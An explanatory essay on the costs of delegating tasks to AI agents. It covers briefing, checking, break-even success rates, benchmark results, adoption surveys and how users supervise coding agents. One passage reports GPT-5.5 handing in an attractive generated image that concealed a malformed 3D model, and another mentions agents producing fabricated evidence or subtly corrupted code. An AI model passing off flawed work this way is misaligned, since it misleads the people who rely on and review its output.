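# Why delegating work to AI agents is hard to adopt: briefing, checking and guiding autonomous systems

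## What handing a task to an AI agent involves and costs

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet program, to carry out a task of many steps and return finished work with little human input along the way. A conversational assistant answers one message at a time and leaves the user to carry out the steps. If a user needs to merge two customer lists, for example, an assistant explains how or supplies a formula to paste in, while an agent returns the merged list. The same model can serve in both roles. OpenAI's release note *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists one family of models for ordinary chat and for two agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work.

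Using an AI agent is a form of delegation. The user hands over a whole task, including the choice of how to do it, but remains responsible for the result. Most people do not do this daily, and the entrepreneur Paras Chopra argues in *Why AI agents aren’t adopted widely* (Inverted Passion, 2026) that this is because delegating is a learned skill. Other writers blame the work of checking, a reluctance to give up control, or agents that were until recently too unreliable to be worth using. Each explanation is partly about the burden on the person who delegates, and a single piece of office work can show where that burden arises.

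### One office task from start to finish

The task comes from GDPval, a test of AI models on professional work. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, based on work they had done (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a human expert's finished work for comparison. One request, reproduced on the *GDPval* poster (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), concerns a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, whose team takes reservations for a secondary membership that lets incoming members live on the property while they buy or build a house. The team needs a standard operating procedure in the form of a branded PDF, with screenshots, that leads a colleague through a reservation step by step.

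An assistant could draft the wording, but the concierge would still have to paste it into a document, place the screenshots and fix the layout. An agent can open the source files and return the PDF. The concierge first has to recognize that an agent could do this job, which is not obvious because agents are good at some complex tasks and bad at others that look similar. *Management as AI superpower*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing by Ethan Mollick, a business school professor at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from this unevenness.

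The next step is to write the brief, the agent's instructions. Mollick says a good brief covers the purpose, the limits of the agent's authority, the outputs wanted, any interim outputs, what "done" looks like, and what the agent should check before it reports back. The golf club brief explains the purpose, format and readership well, but it doesn't limit the agent's authority or request an interim draft. Those omissions matter little for a PDF, but they would matter a great deal if the agent were also going to change live reservations.

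The agent also needs context it lacks, such as files, history, preferences and unwritten rules. In the test, somebody has already attached one document with the reservation steps and another with the screenshots. At a real club, the concierge might have to create both. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that real work often includes this effort and that their test leaves it out. They also measured the effect of missing context by shortening the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, did worse because it struggled to work out the missing background.

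While the agent works, the concierge may have to watch it, approve actions, answer questions and redirect it. According to OpenAI's September 2026 release note, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, continues with whatever doesn't depend on the reply, and waits for the user on consequential decisions. Safety checks can also pause a task until the user reviews an action. In OpenAI's simulations, the model took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The concierge can do other work for most of that time, but the agent's requests interrupt it.

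Someone then has to check whether the finished PDF is right. For the concierge, that means following the written steps in the booking system and seeing whether each screenshot matches. Experts who rejected AI work in GDPval did so most often because the model had not fully followed the instructions. GPT-5, however, lost mainly on formatting, and more than half of the PDFs it generated contained stray black squares. A longer prompt that told the model to convert its pages to images and inspect them removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Time spent on the brief can therefore raise the success rate or shorten the check.

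If the document fails, the concierge can repair it, send it back with comments, or write the procedure by hand after all. Chopra gathers these costs into a ledger:

*Net delegation value = work avoided − discovery − briefing − supervision − recovery − perceived risk*

Discovery means noticing, and recovery means repairing. Chopra does not list checking separately, but elsewhere counts verifying outputs among the things a user of agents must do, so the work of checking has to be counted under supervision or recovery. It is better to list it separately. Human graders in GDPval took 109 minutes on average to review one piece of AI work, more than a quarter of the time an expert would have needed to do the task.

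### How much time delegation saves

Part of the ledger translates directly into hours. Suppose a task takes H hours by hand. Briefing takes b hours, with any supervision counted in, and checking takes v. The success rate, p, is the probability that the agent's work is acceptable to the person who asked for it, and that person redoes failures by hand. Briefing and checking cost b + v whatever happens. With probability 1 − p the person then spends H hours as well. The expected saving is

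*H − [b + v + (1 − p)H] = pH − b − v*

so delegation pays when p exceeds (b + v)/H, which is the overhead as a fraction of the time the task takes by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues use the same expression, with the model's running time in place of b. Mollick puts it in words, as a trade between "Human Baseline Time" and "AI Process Time", the time it takes to request, wait for and evaluate an output, with the probability of success deciding how often the trade comes off.

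If a one-hour task needs a five-minute brief and a thirty-minute check, delegating it takes 35 minutes of the user's time, or 58% of the hour. An agent that succeeds less than 58% of the time therefore wastes the user's time on average, however fast it works. At a success rate of 72%, the average saving is only about eight minutes. A success saves 25 minutes, but a failure turns a one-hour job into a 95-minute one.

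Mollick's main example is a longer task, which takes seven hours. Checking the result takes one hour, and the agent succeeds 72% of the time. Leaving out the time spent on briefing, the average saving is 0.72 × 7 − 1, or 4.04 hours. Mollick's own figure is about three hours, which implies that writing the prompt and waiting take roughly one hour. With two hours spent on briefing, waiting and checking, the break-even success rate is 2/7, or 29%, half the rate for the one-hour task.

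A calculation with no briefing time also gives a saving of about three hours. The experts' measured averages in GDPval were 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review one, and 0.72 × 404 − 109 comes to 182 minutes. Mollick does not show the working, so the essay may rest on either calculation. If the measured review time is the right one, an hour of briefing cuts the saving to about two hours.

The same measured averages put the break-even win rate at 27%, before counting the time spent on briefing, and the models of 2024 and 2025 fell on both sides of it. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, experts worked at 0.87 times their unaided speed. With the later o4-mini, at 29.1%, they worked at 1.02 times that speed, and with GPT-5, at 39.0%, at 1.12 times. GPT-5 took only four or five minutes to produce a deliverable, about ninety times faster than the expert, but reviewing and redoing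 its work used up almost all of the time saved. Money matters less. By the paper's figures, an expert's work on a task cost $361, a review $86, and GPT-5's attempt under a dollar.

The formula is deliberately crude, and two of its assumptions count against agents. First, it treats a failed draft as worthless. If repairing a bad result in the one-hour case takes thirty minutes instead of the full hour, the break-even success rate drops from 58% to 17%. Second, it allows only one attempt. If the user keeps asking for new versions until one passes, and each has the same chance of success, GPT-5's speed-up rises from 1.12 to 1.39, while GPT-4o's falls from 0.87 to 0.46. Under that assumption, retrying enlarges a gain or a loss but never turns one into the other. In practice the odds ought to improve with each round, because the professional adjusts the prompt and gets quicker at reviewing, as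 Patwardhan and colleagues point out, although an agent that fails a task once may also fail it every time.

A reader commenting on Mollick's essay raises a different objection, that the equation treats briefing and evaluation as waste even though explaining an idea often prompts a person to rethink it. This is more likely with a business plan than with an expense claim.

### What the 72% measures, and what has changed since

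The 72% figure, now out of date, comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). It reported that expert judges rated the work of GPT‑5.2 Thinking as better than or equal to the human expert's in 70.9% of comparisons, and that of the more expensive GPT‑5.2 Pro in 74.1%. The judges preferred the model's work outright in 49.8% of comparisons for Thinking and 60.0% for Pro.

In the formula, p is the probability that the work is acceptable, which may be higher or lower than the rate at which a model wins or ties. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". GPT-5 won or tied in 38.8% of comparisons, so if the sample is typical of its losses, about 82% of its work was fit for use. A user who needs a serviceable document would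 therefore use a much higher p for the same model than a user who needs one as good as an expert's.

A win, though, shows only that the judges preferred one document to another, and the human version may have been poor. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham, of the research group Epoch AI, add that little is known about whether the judges thought like paying customers or reacted to surface qualities. They also stress that the tasks are self-contained, with all the relevant information supplied and no back-and-forth. A success rate measured on such tasks depends on a good brief and complete context, so anyone who uses it should also count the full effort of producing them.

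The Remote Labor Index applies a stricter standard than GDPval to different work. It consists of real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports acceptance rates of 2.5% for GPT‑5.2, 6.3% for GPT‑5.5 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. These rates are far below those on GDPval, but the stricter standard can explain only part of the gap. The projects also took freelancers 29 hours on average, and most call for 3D models, video or design, where current models are weaker.

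Scores on GDPval have kept rising. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT‑5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In Mollick's example, with two hours of overhead, a rate of 84.9% would raise the saving from three hours to almost four.

Later models have no published rate of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI reported Elo ratings on the GDPval tasks, which score models by comparing them with one another. GPT‑5.6 Sol was 254 points above GPT‑5.5, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about four comparisons in five. By late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1830. Brand and Burnham noted of an earlier version that such ratings involve no human work and so cannot yield an absolute score. The current value of p on these tasks is very probably above 84.9%, but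 we cannot tell from the ratings how far above.

### Errors that slip through, and the cost of learning

So far the check has been perfect. Suppose instead that it catches a bad result with probability q, and that a missed error costs L, measured in hours of work or their equivalent. When the check catches a failure, the person redoes the task at a cost of H. When it misses one, the person skips the redoing and pays L later. The expected saving becomes

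*pH − b − v − (1 − p)(1 − q)(L − H)*

The new term is the probability of an unnoticed failure multiplied by how much worse the error (L) is than redoing the work (H). If L is smaller than H, the term favours delegation, which is why few people proofread a shopping list carefully.

With p at 72% and a check that catches four errors in five, 5.6% of tasks end in an unnoticed failure. The eight-minute saving on the one-hour task disappears if each missed error loses about three and a half hours. On Mollick's seven-hour task, delegating still saves time until each missed error loses about 61 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues left these losses out of their calculation, though they say that catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers.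 A fair comparison would also count the errors people make when they work by hand, which the paper omits too.

The value of q depends on the person, the time spent checking, and how well the faults are hidden. Because more time raises both v and q, deciding how much to check is itself an economic problem. For one freelance project in the Remote Labor Index, a bathroom redesign, GPT‑5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been based on was untextured and malformed. A client had to open the model to notice. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and calibrated it on older AI models. It passed 17.9% of GPT‑5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%.

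Chopra's "perceived risk" corresponds to the delegator's estimate of this term. Someone who doesn't know how often an agent fails, or how good their own checking is, has to guess p and q. A cautious guess can make a worthwhile delegation look like a bad one.

Learning to use an agent also takes time, mainly at the start. If it takes K hours to find out what an agent can do, connect it to the right files and work out a brief that succeeds, then over n similar tasks the average time saved per task falls by K/n. If K is ten hours, p is 84.9% and the check is again perfect, the user recovers the ten hours on the third occasion for Mollick's seven-hour task and on the thirty-eighth for the one-hour task. Repetition also makes briefing and checking faster, since a brief that worked last month needs only small changes and a practised reviewer knows where the faults tend to be.

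### Why short, varied personal tasks fare worst

Booking a restaurant for friends might take ten minutes by hand. Explaining the date, budget, neighbourhood and dietary restrictions to an agent takes perhaps four minutes, and checking the result takes another three. These figures are invented, but they are not unfair to delegation.

| Task | By hand | Briefing | Checking | Break-even success rate | Average saving at 72% | Average saving at 84.9% |
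|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant booking | 10 min | 4 min | 3 min | 70% | 12 seconds | 1.5 min |
| One-hour office task | 1 h | 5 min | 30 min | 58% | 8 min | 16 min |
| Mollick's task | 7 h | 1 h | 1 h | 29% | 3 h 2 min | 3 h 57 min |

The booking needs a more reliable agent than the day-long task does, and it saves almost no time even when the agent succeeds, because the overhead does not shrink in proportion to the work. The user has to mention the allergy whether the job takes ten minutes or a day. Recovering ten hours of learning time would take about 400 bookings. If the check catches four errors in five, a single missed mistake that wastes an hour, such as a table booked for the wrong evening, is enough to cancel the average gain.

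Agents may succeed more often on short tasks, which would make those tasks more worth delegating. In GDPval, win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, but the Remote Labor Index shows no such decline. Even if the agent never failed, delegating the booking would save only three minutes, because briefing and checking would still take seven.

Varied tasks make delegation harder still. The person who books a restaurant today may need to return a parcel tomorrow and compare insurance policies next week, and each task requires fresh discovery and a new brief, with context that only that person knows. Chopra concludes that the benefits of delegating do not justify the effort for most tasks in personal life, but do for coding and other clear, repeatable professional work. On this account, people in daily life are much better at reacting to what is in front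 of them than at specifying in advance what they want.

By this calculation, some personal tasks are still worth delegating. A tax return takes long enough to justify the briefing and checking. A weekly grocery order is short, but one brief can serve for a year. The formula also values every minute equally, whereas a person who hates filling in forms may happily spend seven minutes on instructions and checks to avoid ten minutes of form-filling.

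## How widely agents are used, and for what work

When people say agent adoption is slow, they may mean access to AI, any use of AI, use of agents, or letting agents work unattended. Far fewer people use agents than use AI, and fewer still leave agents unattended, but most official statistics cover only access and general use.

### Access to AI and everyday use

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, a Census Bureau figure that Goldman Sachs published at the start of December. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives earlier readings from the same survey: 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function, which raised the figure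 to about 18%. The new wording does not explain the rise of about seven points since then. Use is 2.3 points higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

A business counts as a user whether one clerk or the whole staff uses AI, so surveys of individuals are a better guide to people's habits. According to Gallup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. A year earlier, the figures were 45%, 23% and 10%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*.

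Access explains only part of this. In August 2026, 49% of employees said their organization had integrated AI, slightly less than the share who used it, so some people evidently use AI that their employer hasn't integrated. Many others have the tools but seldom use them. In organizations that have introduced AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it several times a week, though managers may be more supportive where AI suits the job.

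Executives use AI lightly too. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The Census Bureau reports a much lower share of firms using AI, probably in part because it counts every establishment equally, regardless of size.

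The highest figures come from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, and nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function. Only 37% attributed any effect on operating profit to AI, about the same as a year before, but profit is a poor measure of use. A company whose staff finish their reports an hour earlier may earn no more as a result, and 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive.

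### How many people use agents

These figures count employees who ask a chatbot for a synonym together with those who hand over a week's bookkeeping. The best recent figures for agents alone come from people who work with software. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. About 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the site's 2025 survey, and 37% used them daily, up from 14%.

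Stack Overflow sells data and software to companies that build or use AI, and its respondents choose to take part. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own channels, so frequent visitors are more likely to answer. The comparison with 2025 is also rough, because it compares a quick poll with that much larger survey. The share of respondents using no AI also rose, from 14% to 21%, which suggests that the two groups differed. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, but its main question on AI use now combines "AI tools or AI agents", so its headline share doesn't show how many respondents use agents.

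Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed companies in general and asked about agents separately from other AI tools. At organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said they had moved beyond experiments and pilots and were scaling agents, up from 27% in 2025. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%, and 41% reported no use of agents. Among all respondents, 47% said their organization was scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents.

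Gallup's data suggest that roughly 8% of US employees overall use AI for automation, the closest category to agent use. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that 52% of employees used AI in the second quarter of 2026, and 16% of those users applied it to automation. This is only a proxy for agent use, since it can include simpler automation and would miss someone who has an agent write a report.

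The companies that make agents could supply better numbers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions that the number of users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, doubled between January and mid-February 2026. It gives no total, so readers cannot tell what share of programmers use the product.

Anthropic's workforce is an extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, calculate that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Anthropic builds agents, and its staff have every reason and opportunity to use them, so the ratio is an example of heavy use but little evidence of how soon others will reach it.

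Most people who use agents seldom leave them unattended. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 63% rarely or never let agents run fully autonomously, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval.

| What is measured | Who, and when | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | US employees, August 2026 | 49% say their employer has integrated AI | Gallup |
| Any use of AI | US business establishments, December 2026 | 25% | Lichtenberg |
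| Any use of AI | US employees, August 2026 | 53% a few times a year or more, 16% daily | Gallup |
| Use of agents | Developers and other professionals, April 2026 | 59% at any frequency, 37% daily | Stack Overflow |
| Use of agents | Organizations above $1 billion in revenue, May–June 2026 | 40% scaling them | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Unattended work | Developers and other professionals, April 2026 | 63% rarely or never allow it | Stack Overflow |

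### Software, other occupations and personal life

Agents are used far more for software engineering than for any other kind of work. Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) made through the interface businesses use to build Claude into their products. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up at most a few per cent.

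The count somewhat exaggerates the gap. A coding agent may edit the same files dozens of times in one job, so software makes up a larger share of actions than of jobs. But the gap also appears in surveys that count people. In Tinkoff and colleagues' breakdown, 31% of respondents at technology companies reported scaling agents in software engineering. Across all industries, the highest share for any function was 12%, in IT.

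Most people who use AI at work use it for tasks other than coding and automation, the uses closest to delegation. Among the users in Kemp's second-quarter figures, 51% used AI for writing and editing and 49% for search or research, while only 16% used it for coding. Scribner (2026), in *How small businesses are really using AI around the country*, reports a similar pattern in a survey of 2,474 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses, in which 64% used AI for written marketing and 15% for coding or debugging. Conversational assistants handle writing and searching well. But users rate AI most highly for coding and automation, where 77% of those who use it say it makes them more productive, compared with 68% for writing.

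Daily use of any kind of AI also varies widely by industry. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology used it every day, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and 8% to 17% in the other seven industries it tracks. In Stack Overflow's poll, however, 36% of respondents in healthcare used *agents* daily. Those respondents are mostly technical staff, so occupation seems to matter more than industry.

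People do hand over whole requests in chat. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude classify conversations on Anthropic's chat service from November 2025. In 52% of them, the user collaborated with the model, for instance by refining a draft over several turns or asking for an explanation. Another 45% were automated, including the 32% in which the user set a task and Claude completed it with minimal back-and-forth. This fully delegated share rose from 27% in January to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged people to work alongside the model. A fully delegated task may also be small, such as writing a birthday message, which takes seconds to brief and check.

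There is less evidence about the use of agents in personal life, since the Census Bureau and Gallup ask about work. Appel and colleagues found that work was the most common use of Claude and that personal use was most frequent in rich countries, but their data covers chats, not agents. Anthropic did observe restaurant reservations among agents' small, well-defined tasks, though they are evidently a small part of the traffic. Productivity and learning tasks dominated in an analysis, cited by Anthropic, of usage at the AI search company Perplexity.

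### How long agents run and how users supervise them

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, is the most detailed record of how people supervise agents in practice. It measured the length of Claude Code's turns, the time the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and that figure hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because there were many new users and people had returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

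Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. By default, it asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when something goes wrong.

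The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the rise in interruptions, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often than less experienced ones. They do not interrupt 91% of turns. Users who stop approving steps also lose the chance to refuse them, so total intervention could fall while interruptions rise. Even so, the numbers make it unlikely that these users have simply stopped watching.

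Users often give part of the brief while the agent is already working, either by answering its questions or by interrupting it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clear up a vague or incomplete request. When people interrupted, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

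Outside Claude Code, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude classified the calls from the surrounding text and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true share is probably lower. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

### Are users too cautious?

Anthropic concludes from these data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder points out that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, make similar arguments. All three companies sell AI and so have an interest in the claim, though it may still be correct.

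Anthropic's evidence suggests that capability alone hasn't limited the length of Claude Code's turns. If it had, the longest turns might have jumped with each new model, but they lengthened steadily. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas even the extreme turns in Claude Code last about 42 minutes.

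The comparison with METR's estimate is the weakest of these. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable, since the five hours are the time a human would need and the 42 minutes are the time the agent runs. At the speed GPT-5 reached in GDPval, 90 times that of a human, a five-hour job would take between three and four minutes, so a short run may already include a lot of delegated work. The ratio for coding is surely different, but without knowing it, we can't conclude from the length of a turn that users are holding agents back.

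By the formula in the previous section, a five-hour task with a 50% chance of success is worth delegating if briefing and checking take less than two and a half hours in total. But a user who skips the check accepts a bad result half the time. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences, unlike a programmer's work on a company's live code.

The evidence from experience is better, because people who know the tool well do supervise it less closely. But some of them may have been confident from the start, and users whom the agent disappointed may have left before reaching 750 sessions. The accounts in the analysis all date from after 19 September 2025, so long-standing users were also using newer models by the time their approval habits changed. Anthropic adds that some of the shift may reflect people changing a default setting they never liked. The fall in interventions among its staff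 is similarly ambiguous, since the agent's success improved over the same months and users' trust may have grown at about the same rate.

Each reading is probably true of some users. Some new users approve harmless steps one at a time, which takes time and protects little. Many experienced users seem to have good reason to be cautious, since they often step in to correct the agent or give it context it lacked. A fair test would compare failures in closely supervised sessions with failures in sessions that users left alone, using the same model on similar tasks. The study's data end in early 2026, before several generations of stronger models, so the size of any gap today is unknown.

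### The pace compared with earlier technologies

AI is spreading quickly by historical standards. Appel and colleagues say that economically important technologies of the twentieth century took around half a century to spread across the United States. They estimate that use of Claude per person could even out between the states in two to five years, roughly ten times faster. They extrapolated from three months of change, and say the pace could be much slower. Use could also even out at a low level. Most importantly, the estimate covers Claude's chat service, whose users may never have tried an agent.

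Surveys of developers measure the speed of adoption more directly. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) shows that the share of its respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Agents then spread through much the same population within about a year, even if the rise in agent use from 31% to 59% overstates the change. Uptake is therefore slow only relative to what is available. Many employees have AI at work but rarely use it, and most regular users do not delegate whole tasks to it.

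### The pattern to explain

Price explains little of this. In Stack Overflow's polls, the share of respondents who saw cost as a barrier to using agents fell from 53% to 38% in a year, and only about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had constrained their use of AI. Developers worry more about accuracy and security, although these concerns have also eased. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% to 47%, and the share for security fell from 56% to 44%.

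Any explanation of agent adoption has to account for why software leads, even though many of the heaviest users there manage nobody. Programmers are used to writing specifications and reviewing other people's code, and they can run a program to see whether it works. They were also the first to get good agents, so their lead could have more than one explanation. Stack Overflow's poll found higher daily use among software architects (52%) and senior executives (50%) than among full-stack developers (40%), which might suggest that experience of directing others helps. But the published percentages fit groups of only about 27 architects and 28 executives, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

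Better models do not always lead to more delegation. The fully delegated share of Claude conversations fell by seven percentage points between August and November 2025, although the models were not getting worse. People also keep supervising agents as they gain experience, but at different moments in the work. The most experienced users of Claude Code stop approving each step but interrupt nearly twice as often as beginners.

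## The view that delegating is a skill few people have practised

On Inverted Passion, Chopra argues that agents are little used because most people have never had to learn how to delegate. Chopra compares using an agent to managing a junior employee and says that most of the world isn't ready or equipped to do that. Chopra spent a decade as a founder before building a team of executive assistants, because the thought of handing arbitrary work to someone else "doesn't come naturally to us".

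People who aren't in the habit of delegating may never notice that they could hand a task over, however good the agent is. Or they may hand it over badly and decide from the poor result that agents don't work. Patterson (2026), in *If you can't delegate to people, you can't delegate to AI either*, describes the second mistake from experience of building AI tools for political campaigns. Most people, Patterson says, try AI once, get a bad result and give up. Patterson finds that the hardest part is getting people to say what they want a project to achieve. They have rarely needed to, because their staff pick up the unspoken rules over years and fill the gaps by intuition.

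Mollick agrees that delegating is a skill, but thinks many people already have it or could learn it. On One Useful Thing, Mollick calls it "management 101", which means explaining what you need, giving useful feedback and finding ways to evaluate work. Managers used to delegate because talent was scarce and expensive. Mollick argues that with agents, the scarce skill is knowing what to ask for.

### What a manager's work becomes with an agent

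In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, the software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis lists what good delegation to a person requires: a clear outcome, enough authority and resources, suitable constraints, progress checks, and a way to escalate problems. In *AI & Humans*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) find much the same list in Anthropic's account of building Claude Research, a feature in which a lead agent assigns searches to other agents. The lead agent had to give each agent a clear objective, the expected output, guidance on tools, and boundaries. When the objective was vague, the agents could return results that were irrelevant or impossible to reconcile.

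The match is striking, but according to the same account, the total computing power such systems use explains 80% of the differences in their performance. Good delegation may help there mainly because it lets many agents work at once. The lead agent is also a model, so the example shows that the principles apply to agents, but not that a human has to apply them.

A person who manages agents first has to choose what to hand over. Spinellis would keep back any task whose result the manager can't evaluate, or whose failures nobody could catch in time. The same rule applies to staff, but an agent's competence is harder to guess because its strengths are so uneven. Agents are also cheap enough that people are tempted to delegate work that wasn't worth doing. In an interview with SafeGraph, Sam Corcos, the chief executive of the health-monitoring start-up Levels, gave advice about human assistants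 that also applies to agents. He suggested first asking whether anyone needs to do a task at all, and then looking for tasks you have been putting off each day for two or three weeks.

The person delegating also has to state the goal and the limits. An employee's training and common sense set many limits that nobody writes down. Spinellis warns that an agent is often unlikely to object, or to notice that a formally correct instruction makes no sense for the organization. Agents do fill gaps in their instructions all the time, so Patterson goes too far in saying that AI does exactly what the user specified. Mollick asked Claude Code for an original 1980s-style adventure game, told it not to ask questions, and got a complete game with artwork from a single prompt. The gaps did no harm because Mollick had no particular game in mind. When the work is for a particular client, though, the agent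 makes plausible guesses about things a colleague of five years would know.

A manager can look in on an employee's work on Friday, but an agent can make thousands of changes before a person would finish one. Checks on an agent therefore make more sense at particular events than at set times, for example before the first email to a customer or the first payment. Spinellis recommends review gates, spending limits, audit trails and actions that are easy to reverse.

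Feedback is the part of delegating that changes most with agents. Correcting an employee improves their later work because they remember the correction. Agents don't normally keep dependable memories of past work, according to Spinellis, so the user has to put the correction somewhere the agent will read it next time. Patterson's rule is to revise the prompt instead of the output. Levels solved a similar problem with its human assistants by having them record their screens whenever they do a recurring task and post the recordings on a page about that task, so that new assistants can learn by watching. Corcos says most people can then repeat the task with more than 90% accuracy.

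Experience managing staff may help least with judging the result. Managers can recognise evasion and inexperience in a person, but Spinellis points out that they have had much less practice at spotting fabricated evidence, subtly corrupted code or fluent reasoning from a false premise. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* suggests that users are better at briefing AI than at questioning its output. When Claude produced something such as a document or code, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in other conversations, and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context. Some presumably ran the code or read the document outside the chat, so these figures may understate how much they checked.

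Anyone who has hired a contractor has practised some of this too. Spinellis adds a lesson from outsourcing: the customer must keep enough expertise to specify the work, assess it and replace the supplier. Boeing gave major sections of its 787 airliner to suppliers around the world and lost some of its ability to see and fix problems. The programme finished nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget. At Barings Bank, which collapsed in 1995, managers let one trader, Nick Leeson, control both the trading and the back office that recorded it. Both companies had plenty of managers, so management experience doesn't guarantee good delegation.

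### The same task briefed twice

Many professions have a standard document for handing over work. Software developers write product requirements documents, and film directors hand over shot lists. The US Marines use a five-paragraph order, which covers the situation, the mission, its execution, administration and command. Mollick says all of these documents work remarkably well as prompts.

Suppose the task is a work dinner. In Athena's *Delegation Diary* (2024), a client of Athena, a company that supplies remote executive assistants, lists what a human assistant needed to know to arrange one, from the criteria for the guest list to the name cards. A weak brief leaves nearly all of it out:

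> Organize a dinner for our clients next month. Somewhere nice, but not too expensive.

A stronger one, in the Marines' order, might read:

> Situation: Twelve of our Chicago clients renew their contracts this spring, and most have never met each other. Last year we took them to a bar that was too loud for conversation.
>
> Mission: Arrange a dinner for eight to ten of them in the second or third week of February, so that they get to know each other and our two account managers.
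>
> Execution: Choose guests from the attached list, starting with those we haven't seen since the summer. Find three restaurants near the office with a quiet private room, and make sure each can cater for a nut allergy. Draft an invitation, a reminder and a thank-you note. The job is done when the room is booked, every guest has replied and I have a seating plan.
>
> Administration: Spend no more than $120 a head, including drinks and service. Use the events calendar and the company booking account.
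>
> Command: Show me the restaurants and the invitation before you contact any clients. After that you can send invitations without asking. Ask me before paying a deposit. If fewer than six people have accepted by 1 February, stop and tell me. Before you report back, check that the booking and the invitation give the same date.

The short version leaves the agent to guess the city, the guests and what counts as expensive. More seriously, it omits whether the agent may write to clients. The long version might take 15 minutes to write, which is reasonable for a job that takes several hours by hand. Athena's client at first found the explaining more trouble than it was worth, but the process became efficient once the client turned the fixed parts into templates.

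Writing the stronger brief requires no knowledge of AI, which supports Mollick's view. But much of it doesn't require management experience either. An events coordinator with no staff would remember to ask about allergies and noise. Experience of delegating probably helps most with the brief's last paragraph, where the writer decides which choices to delegate.

### Mollick's four-day class

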